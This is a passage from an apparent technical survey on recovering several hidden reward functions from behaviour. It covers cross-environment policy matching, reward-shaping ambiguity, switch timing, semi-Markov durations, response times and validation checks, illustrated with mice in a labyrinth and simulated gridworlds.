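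Recent work focuses on reducing the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed set, with guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. *CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person's comparisons between pairs of trajectories, searching for environments in which those comparisons reveal the most about the reward.

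With several intentions, a good environment also has to keep them distinguishable. Suppose the port is worth 2 more than the nest under the water intention and 2 less under the home intention, with no reward for the actions themselves. At γ = 0.9, the mouse heads for the port with probability 0.86 under the water intention and 0.14 under the home intention. These probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at γ = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at γ = 0.1. A large difference between discount factors makes the rewards easier to recover from known policies but the policies harder to separate.

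### Matching intentions across environments

Suppose an analyst has separated K component policies in each of two environments. The equations for V apply only to two policies that come from the same reward, so the analyst has to match policies across the environments. The labels in one environment are unrelated to those in the other, which leaves K! possible pairings. Matching policies by how often each intention is active is unreliable, because a new environment can easily change those frequencies.

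The equations can be used to test a pair, because they always have a solution if the pair is correct but usually don't if it is wrong. With 5 states and 4 actions, there are 20 equations in 10 unknowns. One combination of the unknowns, which corresponds to adding a constant to the reward, has no effect, so a wrong pair has to satisfy 11 extra conditions by coincidence. In general, if the environments satisfy the rank condition, there are |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 such conditions, where |A| is the number of actions. That gives 255 for the labyrinth, but only one for any environment with two actions.

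The nest-and-port mouse has two actions, so its single condition is easy to derive. In the nest, the log-odds of heading for the port are the immediate reward for moving minus that for staying, plus γ[V(port) − V(nest)]. At the port, the log-odds of remaining there are the immediate reward for staying minus that for moving, plus the same term in V. Subtracting one from the other removes V and leaves a number that depends only on the reward, which is the total bonus for moving in the two places. It must be the same in both settings:

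| Component policy | Moves from nest to port | Stays at port | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at γ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| B, at γ = 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.4 |
| C, at γ = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.590 | −1.4 |
| D, at γ = 0.5 | 0.754 | 0.434 | 1.4 |

A therefore belongs with D, and B with C. With more actions, the analyst can find the V₁ and V₂ that best fit the equations and examine the remaining error. Estimated policies never fit perfectly, so the analyst has to judge the error against sampling noise and give less weight to rarely visited states. Testing each component in one environment against each component in the other takes K² tests. For ten intentions, that is 100 tests instead of 3.6 million pairings.

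This is harder when the agent anticipates switches, because its policy under one intention then also depends on its values under the others. The analyst therefore has to test a whole pairing at once, using each environment's switching probabilities.

### When a wrong pairing passes

Let r_w be the water reward and r_h the home reward. A policy for water in environment 1 and a policy for home in environment 2 pass the test if a single reward explains both. That reward must differ from r_w by a shaping term for environment 1 and from r_h by a shaping term for environment 2. A wrong pair therefore passes exactly when r_w − r_h is a sum of two shaping terms, one for each environment.

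This is a serious problem if the environments differ only in their discount factor. Any function g(s) of the state alone is then a sum of two shaping terms, because the parts involving the next state cancel when Φ₁ = −γ₂g/(γ₁ − γ₂) and Φ₂ = γ₁g/(γ₁ − γ₂). If the water and home rewards depend only on the state, the test can't distinguish the right pairing from the wrong one, however many states and actions there are.

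For example, take the mouse for which the port is worth 2 more or 2 less than the nest. If the analyst pairs the water policy at γ = 0.9 with the home policy at γ = 0.5, one reward explains both perfectly:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Nest | 0 | −4.5 |
| Port | 2.5 | 7 |

A patient mouse with this reward usually stays at the port, because after leaving it would have to either remain in the nest or lose 4.5 in reward by returning. An impatient mouse leaves for the reward of 7 and then stays in the nest. The equations have a unique solution up to a constant, so checking the rank condition does not reveal that the reward is wrong.

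Requiring the reward to depend only on the state solves the problem here. Dividing the log-odds of heading for the port by γ then gives 2 for both water policies and −2 for both home policies. Without this assumption, an analyst can change where particular actions lead. If the mouse can stand still and the experimenter closes one corridor of the labyrinth, a wrong pairing of two state-only rewards passes the test only if their difference is constant on each side of the closure. A wrong pairing of water and home rewards concentrated at different nodes would therefore fail, whichever corridor the experimenter closes.

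### If the new environment changes the intentions

All of this assumes that each intention keeps its reward when the environment changes. How much survives if that is false depends on what else changes:

- **Only the frequencies change.** A mouse that doesn't anticipate switching has the same component policies whatever the mixing law is. The results therefore still hold, provided the analyst can separate the intentions in both environments. For an anticipating agent, the analyst has to use the new switching probabilities in the equations.
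- **An intention disappears or a new one appears.** The intentions present in both environments can still be matched and their rewards recovered. An intention seen in only one environment keeps its free V. For example, if closing the port stops the mice from seeking water, the second environment may determine the home reward but adds nothing about the water reward.
- **One reward changes.** If the experimenter sweetens the water, the home reward may still be recoverable by comparing environments. For the water reward, the analyst has only what each environment reveals separately.

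The pairing test can sometimes detect a changed reward, but it has the same limitation as before. Suppose the port is worth 2 more than the nest at γ = 0.9, but only 1 more at γ = 0.5 because the risk of removal makes the mouse nervous there. The equations still have a solution, which includes a penalty of 1.1 for moving to the port and a bonus of 1.1 for leaving it, although the mouse cares about neither. A third setting where the reward should be the same would give the analyst a chance to notice the error.

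Labels that change only how often each intention is active do not fill this gap, because they leave every policy unchanged. Correctly recovered rewards give the policy for each intention in a new environment, but to predict behaviour there, the analyst also has to learn how often each intention will be active.

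## What timing adds

A recording can show when an agent's behaviour changes, how long each intention lasts and how long each decision takes. Knowing when behaviour changes helps if it is unknown how the reward varies over time. The durations of intentions give information about the mixing law, and decision times give information about the component policies.

### When the reward changes

Suppose the reward may be different at every step of a task with T steps, and the observer knows the policy πₜ(a | s) at each step. The earlier formula for the reward then applies at each step, with any values Vₜ(s) that end with V_T = 0:

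rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

In the labyrinth, this leaves 127 free numbers for every step, so infinitely many reward sequences fit any behaviour.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, selects a sequence with the fewest changes. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Start at the end of the task, where the value of every state is zero.
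2. Find the longest stretch ending there that one constant reward can explain. Testing a stretch means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and a binary search finds the longest one.
3. Record a switch at the start of the stretch, and keep the values V that the solution gives there.
4. Repeat from that point until the stretches reach the first step.

A different choice of values in step 3 could not have made the next stretch longer. If a constant reward explains a stretch with one set of values at its end, potential shaping turns it into another constant reward that explains the same stretch with any other set. (The published proof adjusts only the stretch's last reward, which would stop the reward from being constant, but shaping every step by the same amount repairs it.)

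Shehab, Tercan and Ozay tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. They scored the inferred stretches with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and averages 0 for random guesses. The results are averages over ten random sets of rewards:

| Demonstrations | Adjusted Rand index | Switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
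| exact policy known | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

The method needs so much data because it estimates a separate policy for every state at every step. Eight million demonstrations provide about 320,000 visits to each state at each step. At the confidence level used in the test, this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the log-probability of an action that the agent takes a fifth of the time. With 200,000 demonstrations the uncertainty is 0.14, which is large enough to hide a small change in reward. The 238 labyrinth sequences would provide about two visits to each node at each step.

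Pooling demonstrations in this way also assumes that the reward function switches at the same moment in every demonstration. If each mouse gets thirsty at a different time, the pooled policy is an average that no single mouse follows.

### The number of switches is fixed, but their dates may not be

A known policy determines the smallest number of switches that fits it, though the true number may be larger. The dates of the switches are less certain. The algorithm extends each stretch as far back as possible, so it returns the earliest date that the last switch, the second-to-last switch, and so on can have in any sequence that fits the policy.

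Take the mouse with a nest and a water port, with γ = 0.9 and three steps. From either place, it heads for the port with probability 0.8 at the first step and 0.5 at the second and third. No constant reward can produce this. At the last step only immediate rewards matter, so a constant reward could not favour heading for either place. The port's advantage over the nest would then be the same at every step, and the mouse would behave alike at the first and second steps. One switch is enough, but it can come at two different times:

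| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch after step 1 | 1.39 for heading to the port | no reward | no reward |
| Switch after step 2 | 1.54 for being at the port | 1.54 for being at the port | no reward |

In the second explanation, a mouse that heads for the port at step 1 arrives while the port is still worth 1.54, or 1.39 after discounting. A mouse that heads there at step 2 arrives too late. The algorithm would return the first date even if the second were true.

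This can happen in any environment if the change in reward depends only on the state. The analyst can replace the extra reward for being in a state with a discounted reward for heading there, which moves the switch one step earlier without changing the behaviour. The grid test could not reveal this because its rewards were random for every combination of state and action. Running the search forwards from the first step would give the latest possible date for each switch, and comparing the two sets of dates would show how precisely each switch can be dated from the data.

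The example also depends on how far ahead the mouse looks. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay assume an agent that knows in advance exactly when and how its reward will change, so its behaviour can change before its reward does. If the mouse instead expected its present goal to last, the change in its behaviour after step 1 would show when the switch happened.

### Gradual changes

Rewards may also change too often to be described well by a minimal number of switches. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay therefore look for the fewest fixed maps whose weighted blends give the reward at each time, without assuming that the weights drift smoothly. They treat the rewards at successive times as the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the number of maps needed. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values.

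They tested the rewards by computing new policies for two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares where the agent tends to get stuck. With barriers, the new policy gave the true agent's behaviour a log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the best possible policy and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. Reusing the old grid's policy unchanged scored −1.285, which was better than dynamic IRL. In the sticky grid, dynamic IRL beat the old policy. The maps can still be remixed as described earlier, and the researchers aligned them with the true maps before the comparison.

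An analyst who only wants to follow the current reward does not need dates or maps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an estimator with a constant step size, so new observations never lose their influence. The analysis assumes that the true reward jumps according to a Markov chain, but an analyst can use the estimator without knowing the chain.

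### How long an intention lasts

In a Markov chain, an intention is equally likely to end at every step, however long it has lasted. If a mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.9, its intentions last ten steps on average, but 27 percent of them last three steps or fewer. Intentions that end through satiation or fatigue should be less likely to end early, because a mouse that has just started looking for water has little reason to stop.

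A semi-Markov model can represent this. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) describes its two parts: a table of probabilities for which state comes next, with no state following itself, and a distribution of durations for each state. Suppose durations are one step plus a Poisson number with mean nine. The average is again ten steps, but an intention that has lasted to its third step has a 0.5 percent chance of ending there, compared with 24 percent at the tenth step and 44 percent at the fifteenth.

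Although the observer never sees the intentions, their durations leave a trace in the behaviour. For the mouse with left-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the table compares memoryless switching with the extreme case in which every intention lasts exactly ten steps and the recording starts at a random point:

| Distance between two choices | Probability that both are left, memoryless | Probability that both are left, exactly ten steps |
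|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 2 steps | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| 5 steps | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| 10 steps | 0.267 | 0.090 |

An analyst can't tell these mice apart from neighbouring choices but can easily do so from choices ten steps apart. To learn how long intentions last, the analyst therefore needs to compare choices about as far apart as a typical intention lasts. A single objective with a long enough memory could still produce the same pattern.

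Modelling how long each hidden state lasts need not add parameters. According to *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, a model with three hidden states and Poisson durations has eight parameters for switching, the same number as an ordinary three-state Markov chain. By comparison, a fourth intention in the labyrinth would add 381 parameters for its policy alone.

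Ignoring durations can also lead an analyst to count too many intentions. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (2019) shows that five identical copies of one state, visited in order, behave like a single state that lasts at least five steps. Adding near-copies of an intention can therefore let a Markov model imitate unusual durations. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated seven kinds of structure that a basic hidden Markov model ignores, including durations that don't follow the distribution the model assumes. They conclude that extra states often absorb such structure, so AIC and BIC tend to select too many. This could explain why SWIRL found two similar exploration maps with four intentions, though nobody has tested it.

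*Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021) uses the copies to rewrite a model with flexible durations exactly as a Markov chain, which standard algorithms can fit. But the hidden Markov theorems discussed earlier do not cover the rewritten chain, because they require different hidden states to have different policies.

Switching may depend on events as well as on elapsed time. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent in a 5 × 5 grid that grew more frustrated each time it hit a barrier. After c hits, it gave up its goal with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and the count reset when it switched. A model of durations alone would not capture this, because the agent can spend a long time away from barriers without growing more frustrated. PRISM's recurrent network can count hits, whereas HIQL's Markov chain cannot. Yet PRISM recovered only slightly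 better values, so getting the timing of switches wrong did little damage to the rewards in this simulation. The average error for the "abandon" intention was 5.6 with PRISM and 6.1 with HIQL, and for the original goal it was 2.4 with PRISM and 2.5 with HIQL.

### What merging repeated steps removes

Researchers often merge repeated observations to focus on transitions. Ke and colleagues did this with their recordings of mice in an empty arena, which left 159 sequences of 300 steps, where each step is one "syllable" of behaviour.

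After merging, a long bout of grooming and a brief sniff each count as one step, so the duration of an intention is measured in changes of behaviour instead of seconds. This can make memoryless switching look as if it depended on what the mouse is doing. If a mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.99 per video frame, it keeps it through a 30-frame bout of grooming with probability 0.74 and through a 3-frame sniff with probability 0.97. In a model of the merged steps, grooming would appear to make the mouse switch intentions. Ke and colleagues found that letting switching depend on the current syllable improved the fit, and merging may have produced part of that improvement.

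Adding memory to the reward lowered the held-out log-likelihood on these data, which Ke and colleagues attribute to the uneven time between merged steps. They also take the result to suggest that the mice's behaviour has no long-term memory. But if the uneven timing explains the drop, the result is poor evidence that long-term memory is absent.

Uneven time steps also can't fully explain the drop. A model with memory can reproduce the simpler model by ignoring the previous syllable, so a lower held-out score means the model fitted noise in the training data or the optimisation did not find the best parameters. Merging may explain why memory did not help, but overfitting more likely explains why it lowered the score. Keeping the length of each bout as an extra observation would allow a fairer test.

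Cutting a recording into pieces causes a smaller problem. Many of the 500-step labyrinth sequences must begin in the middle of an intention, and a random cut is more likely to fall within a long intention than a short one. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* therefore gives the first state in such a sequence its own distribution of remaining time.

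### How long a decision takes

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (working paper 2018, journal version 2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal preferences that noisy choices do not. Suppose a person chooses between x and y many times, and the difference in utility each time is its true average plus noise. If the noise can have any distribution, choosing x most of the time does not prove that the person prefers x on average, because they might usually like x slightly more but occasionally like y far more.

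In their example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the certain payment 60 percent of the time, even though the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher.

Response times help because people decide faster when one option is much better. If the person occasionally liked y far more, some choices of y would be very quick. Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if, for every t,

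(1 − p) F_y(t) ≤ p F_x(t)

The condition means that, by any deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. Each deadline corresponds to a size of utility difference, so differences of at least any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average difference therefore cannot favour y. In the lottery example, the quickest choices are all for the lottery, but most choices overall are for the certain payment. The condition then holds in neither direction, so the test is inconclusive rather than wrong.

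The theorem covers choices between two options. It assumes that the noise averages zero and that response time falls as the utility difference grows, by the same rule whichever option is chosen. The theorem still holds if the response times contain independent noise, as long as that noise does not systematically reverse this relationship.

If the noise is also symmetric, response times reveal preferences between options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a person prefers z to both x and y. For each pair, take the time by which z has been chosen in a share 1 − p of all trials, where p is the probability of choosing z. By symmetry, this is the response time for a difference of twice the average, so the pair with the longer time has the smaller average difference. If that pair is z and x, the person prefers x to y.

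These results concern averages. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the noise can also represent differences between people, and then the theorem identifies the population's average preference. For a mouse that wants water half the time and its nest the other half, the theorem would identify which direction the mouse prefers on average at a junction, but nothing about either goal separately.

### Response times with several hidden rewards

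Most recent work on reward learning uses a more specific model, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates noisily at an average rate v, the difference in reward between the two options, until it reaches a boundary at b or −b and triggers a choice. A larger b means more caution. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so choices alone reveal only the product of caution and reward difference. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) finds that reward sensitivity in the softmax formula is proportional to caution. Response times can separate the two, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses them to do so in an experiment on choices over time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength when training reward models. *Preference Learning with Response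 Time* (2025) explicitly assumes that everyone has the same reward.

Two papers from May 2026 do allow several hidden rewards, but neither gives a way to tell them apart when the choices are unlabelled. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) consider anonymous people who each make one choice. Their method estimates b from the fastest responses, then weights each choice according to its response time so that the weighted choices average to the mean reward difference. This recovers the population's average reward, which choices alone can't determine.

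A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimated direction of the average preference was about 3.6 degrees from the target when the method used response times and about 6.5 degrees when it did not. Both errors are small, and the target was an average of models fitted to each person's choices.

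Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to infer the reward of a new type of person from a few examples. In a test on simulated people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69 to 88 percent. With 16 examples from a real experiment on food choices, adding them raised accuracy from 63 to 71 percent. But the researchers grouped the examples by type beforehand, so the model did not have to work out which choices shared a reward. They describe adaptation from choices alone as impossible, but they prove this only for a simplified model that applies one fixed linear rule to everyone. Ordinary logistic regression could recover each type's reward from enough of that type's choices.

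The drift-diffusion model implies that response times could provide information that choices alone do not. With one choice per demonstration and no response times, an observer could not distinguish left-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from left-probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But with b = 1, the average decision takes 0.73 units of time in the first case and 0.94 in the second, because the mice in the first case have stronger preferences.

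The full distribution of response times gives more than this average. If V is the reward difference for a randomly chosen mouse, the probability density of choice z (+1 for left, −1 for right) at time t is proportional to

f(t) · E[exp(zbV − V²t/2)]

where f(t) is the density of response times for a mouse with no preference. Each strength of preference |V| contributes a term that decays at its own rate, V²/2, and the balance of left and right choices at that rate shows how many mice lean each way. By the uniqueness of Laplace transforms, the exact distribution of choices and times therefore determines the whole distribution of V once b is known. One timed choice per demonstration would identify the left-probabilities and their shares, even for a mouse that picks a new intention at every step.

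This would be hard with real data. Separating exponentials with similar decay rates takes very precise measurements, and the time a mouse spends at a junction also depends on how fast it is running. The argument also assumes that every intention has the same b. If thirst makes a mouse hasty as well as keen on water, its quick choices will make that preference look stronger than it is. Even perfectly measured response times would leave each intention's V(s) undetermined, because potential shaping changes neither the choice nor the time it takes.

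## Testing whether the recovered rewards are right

Nobody knows a mouse's true rewards, so researchers test their methods on simulated agents whose rewards they chose themselves. Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on the artificial agent mentioned earlier, which alternated between home and a water port, using 200 trajectories of 500 steps in a 5 × 5 grid. They fitted five models to 80 percent of the trajectories and scored them on the rest, over ten runs:

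| Model | Predicts better than one reward | Finds the segments reliably | Recovers the rewards accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | – | – | no |
| Basic switching model | yes | no | no |
| Switching, with memory in the reward | yes | no | no |
| Switching that depends on location | yes | yes | no |
| Full model, with both | yes | yes | yes |

All four switching models would have seemed successful on prediction alone. The test also favoured the full model, which had the same kind of memory and switching rule as the simulated agent. The full model still gave reasonable results when Ke and colleagues permuted up to about 30 percent of the states and actions in the training data. This shows that the model tolerates noise, but not whether it would work if its assumptions were wrong.

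### Expected value difference

Ke and colleagues scored the rewards by their correlation with the true ones. This measure can penalise a fitted reward that differs from the truth only by potential shaping. The expected value difference avoids this by scoring what the reward leads an agent to do:

1. Compute the policy for the inferred reward.
2. Let that policy act in the environment, and add up the discounted true reward it collects.
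3. Subtract this from what the policy for the true reward collects.

A score of zero means that acting on the inferred reward loses no value. Papers calculate the score differently. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) uses the best policy for each reward and averages over starting states. Zhu and colleagues use softmax policies and square the differences between state values, while Sheng and colleagues report absolute differences. The three papers' scores are therefore not comparable.

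Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM with a single-reward model in the frustration gridworld, where the agent gives up its goal after hitting barriers. The single-reward model had a lower expected value difference than PRISM for the main goal (2.06 against 2.40) but a higher one for the "abandon" goal (6.74 against 5.60). Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest value under both intentions, but their table shows otherwise for the main goal. The gap of 0.34 there is about as large as the spread reported for PRISM, so it is safest to conclude that the second intention brought no improvement for that goal.

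A likely reason is that the single reward was learned from every step, and most steps may have served the main goal. PRISM divided the same steps between two rewards and may have assigned some of them wrongly. If we weight the error on each goal by how often that goal is active, the single reward has the lower average error when the main goal is active more than 77 percent of the time.

Yet PRISM predicted held-out actions better. A model can predict actions better but recover rewards worse because the two are measured differently. Held-out log-likelihood depends on the probabilities the model gives to the agent's actions, and so partly on how well it tracks the timing of switches. The expected value difference ignores timing and evaluates each policy even in states that the agent may seldom have visited. In a similar gridworld, Zhu and colleagues found that dynamic IRL predicted behaviour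 worse than HIQL. At one smoothness setting, it recovered the main goal better, with an error of 2.97 compared with HIQL's 5.58, but it recovered the other goal poorly.

Grouping the demonstrations correctly does not guarantee that the learned rewards are right. Mone and colleagues tested an existing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on a simulated hopping robot with three kinds of behaviour. The method grouped the demonstrations perfectly when set to find three kinds, but barely better than chance when set to find twelve, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.13. In both cases, the learned rewards were equally far from the true ones, at a distance of 0.70, where 0 is a perfect match.

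The expected value difference can also miss errors. The three rewards that gave the nest-and-port mouse the same policy at γ = 0.9 all score zero there. At γ = 0.5 they predict very different behaviour, but the measure can still miss the error. Suppose the true reward consists of the bonuses for being at the port and for moving, but the analyst infers the reward that sets staying to zero. Starting from the nest at γ = 0.5, the policy for the wrong reward collects 1.69 in true reward, while the policy for the true reward collects only 1.60. A softmax agent does not maximise its reward, so a policy based on the wrong reward can collect more if it chooses less randomly. Comparing predicted actions as well as values can reveal such errors. The measures are best chosen before fitting, since different measures can rank models differently, as they did for the Arctic ships.

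### Matching inferred intentions to true ones

The analyst must match each inferred intention to a true one before computing any of these errors. Zhu and colleagues assign each inferred intention to the true one it fits best. Errors look smaller when the analyst chooses the pairing after seeing them.

Suppose a method's recovered rewards contain no information about the true ones, and the error between each recovered reward and each true reward is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 6. The best one-to-one pairing then has an average error of 3.75 with two intentions, 2.7 with three and 0.9 with ten. Real errors are not independent draws, but choosing the best of K! pairings still lowers the average error, and this effect grows with K.

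Snoswell and colleagues propose a generalised expected value difference for comparing true and inferred models whose intentions differ in number or frequency. It splits each true reward's share among the inferred rewards, and each inferred reward's share among the true ones, in the way that gives the lowest average error. Every true reward must be matched for its full share, so matching two inferred rewards to the same true one can't hide a missed intention. The matching is still the "most optimistic" one, in their words, and missing a rare intention adds little to the average error. For example, missing an intention that is active 5 percent of the time, with an error of 10, adds only 0.5.

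A fairer test would pair the recovered rewards with the true ones by comparing component policies on one half of the simulated data, then measure the errors on the other half. Repeating this test with a method fitted to shuffled demonstrations would show how much of the apparent success comes from the pairing.

### Five checks

Real recordings don't include the true rewards, but an analyst can still look for signs that the recovered rewards are wrong. The checks below adapt standard practice for modelling behaviour, which Wilson and Collins (2019) explain for beginners in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*.

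| Check | What failure looks like | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refit from many starting points | the best fit appears only once or twice | seldom; try more or better starts |
| 2. List the distinct solutions that fit nearly as well | different policies or mixing laws have similar likelihoods | yes, unless they are exactly tied |
| 3. Simulate from the fitted model and refit | the refitted values scatter widely or miss in one direction | yes, if the errors shrink as the simulated data grow |
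| 4. Simulate from a rival model and fit the original one | the method finds intentions that were not there | usually not |
| 5. Predict behaviour in a changed environment | predictions are no better than reusing the old policy | no; record behaviour in other environments |

### Starting points and near-ties

Snoswell and colleagues measured how much starting values matter when EM clusters whole demonstrations. Their simulated agents crossed a grid from bottom to top, each preferring one of three kinds of terrain. The researchers ran 100 repetitions on random maps, with 100 demonstrations each, and compared random starts with a start that first clusters the demonstrations by the terrain they cross. In this table, lower is better throughout:

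| Start | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Generalised expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters first | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels given | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Random starts made the likelihood score only 2 percent worse but the reward error 82 percent higher. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that EM has many local optima with nearly equal likelihoods and very different rewards. The uncertainty intervals for the likelihoods overlap, but they also include variation between maps. Comparing several starts on the same map would show more clearly whether a worse likelihood indicates a larger reward error.

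Starting values do not always matter this much. When Snoswell and colleagues applied the method to taxi routes in Porto, the rewards were largely similar whichever start they used. *Characterising Eye Movement Events with an Unsupervised Hidden Markov Model* found that starting values did not affect recovery in its simulations.

Mone and colleagues later extended the clusters-first idea with a behaviour-first method that also infers the number of clusters. On a simulated arm that reaches for one of six targets, it found twelve clusters, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target. The twelve recovered rewards were on average 0.71 from the true reward, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the number of clusters set to six. Taking the larger of the two rewards for each target reduced this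 average from 0.71 to 0.54.

Merging clusters did not automatically help, since it made no difference for Ess-InfoGAIL with twelve clusters. But an analyst of real data would have to work out which clusters share a goal. Even stable clusters, found from every start, can represent ways of moving rather than goals.

After the refits, the analyst should keep every distinct solution that fits nearly as well as the best. Two solutions are distinct if their component policies or mixing laws still differ after the components are relabelled to match as closely as possible. If only the rewards differ, the cause is probably shaping, and the analyst can compare quantities that shaping does not change, such as preferences between routes with the same start, end and length.

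Averaging log-likelihood per step can make a large difference between solutions look small. Over the 119,000 steps of the labyrinth sequences, a difference of 0.001 per step adds up to 119 units of log-likelihood, which would be decisive if the model were exactly right. The model never is, so a more cautious rule is to drop a solution only if it predicts worse for most of the individual mice.

Random starts can also fail to reveal a tie if the resulting fits are close together. To check for ties, the analyst can fix a quantity, such as the share of the water intention, at each of several values and refit everything else each time. In the earlier mixture with two choices per demonstration, this would show that all shares from about 0.39 to 0.61 fit equally well.

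### Recovering the model's own simulations

*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes the third check in four steps: fit the model to real data, simulate new data from the fitted model, refit the model to the simulated data, and compare the two sets of estimates. The refits should use the same kind of starting points as the original fit, because starting them at the values used to simulate the data would only show that the algorithm can stay there.

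Because simulated data are easy to generate, this check can also show whether a longer recording would help. If the problem is sampling noise, four times as much data should roughly halve the scatter. If the scatter stays the same, the cause is either a tie or a failure of the optimisation. The benefit of more data can differ between parts of a model. In the eye-movement simulations, larger samples slightly improved most parameter estimates but did not help the model label each moment more accurately.

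This check can't reveal the ambiguity from potential shaping. HIQL, for example, always returns rewards that average zero at each node. A reward fitted by HIQL already has this property, so HIQL will recover it from simulated data and appear to pass the check. The analyst can expose the ambiguity by adding a shaping term to the fitted reward before simulating. The term doesn't change the behaviour, so HIQL returns the fitted reward without it, and the difference between the two rewards shows what the data can't determine.

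### A false recovery

Consider a mouse that has a single objective throughout but remembers its last two turns. At a junction, it repeats its last turn with probability 0.805 if those two turns were the same and 0.605 if they were different. The data are many separate records of three consecutive choices.

An analyst who assumes no memory and one intention finds that the mouse goes left half the time, with a held-out log-likelihood of −0.69 per choice. Assuming two intentions raises the score to −0.60, the best any model can achieve on these records. In this fit, the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 under one intention and 0.1 under the other, and keeps its current intention from one choice to the next with probability 0.9. The analyst might name the intentions "water" and "home".

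The first three checks all succeed. Three consecutive choices determine such a model uniquely, so with enough data the good fits agree, no different solution fits nearly as well, and refitting data simulated from the fitted model recovers the same numbers. But the mouse never changed its goal, so the fitted probabilities are false, and more records of the same length would only make them more precise.

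Longer records do not always help either. A mouse that repeats its last turn with probability 0.756 behaves exactly like one that always goes left under one intention, always goes right under the other, and keeps its intention with probability 0.756, so no recording of undisturbed choices can tell the two mice apart.

In the fourth check, the analyst simulates a mouse with memory and fits two intentions to the data. The method recovers the same two intentions as before, so finding them in real data is not evidence of switching. Switching can also be mistaken for memory. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* found that data simulated from a model with two hidden states reproduced the apparent effects of past behaviour on monkeys' decisions.

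In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, AIC and BIC selected too many hidden states when the fitted model left out memory or other structure in the data. A third criterion, ICL, did very well, but it favours states that don't overlap, and intentions often overlap. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) adds that using AIC or BIC to count hidden states has no derived theoretical justification. A rival simulation is therefore a useful check on any number of intentions chosen from real data.

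*The value of confidence* reports such tests in both directions: how often data from model X are best fitted by model Y, and how often data best fitted by Y came from X. Suppose a method reports two intentions for 95 percent of datasets simulated with switching and for 40 percent of those simulated with memory alone. If both kinds of dataset are equally common, a report of two intentions is right about 70 percent of the time. An analyst usually needs this last probability, but it depends on which rival models are compared and how plausible each one is.

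### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

An experimenter can distinguish the mouse with two-turn memory from the mouse that switches intentions by forcing two turns. After the mouse has turned left twice, the experimenter blocks the left arm for the next two choices, so that the mouse has to turn right. At the next free choice, the switching mouse goes left with probability 0.70, because it probably still has the intention that favours left. The mouse with memory goes left with probability 0.20, because its last two turns were right. Twenty such trials distinguish the two mice about as well as 2,400 undisturbed records of four choices do when the analyst uses the whole pattern of turns in each record. (The earlier figure of 240,000 records was for an analyst who uses only the frequency of four left turns.) The test assumes that the mouse remembers forced turns like any others and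 that the blocked arm does not change its goal. The agent in the frustration gridworld would violate the second assumption.

The same approach tests the rewards themselves. The analyst computes each intention's policy for the new environment before seeing any behaviour there. A new environment can change how often each intention is active, so the analyst can reasonably re-estimate the mixing law from part of the new data, holding the rewards fixed, and score the predictions on the rest. This score can be compared with that of the old policy reused unchanged, which beat dynamic IRL's inferred reward in one of the altered grids described earlier. It can also be compared with the score of a model fitted from scratch to the new behaviour, which shows how predictable that behaviour is.

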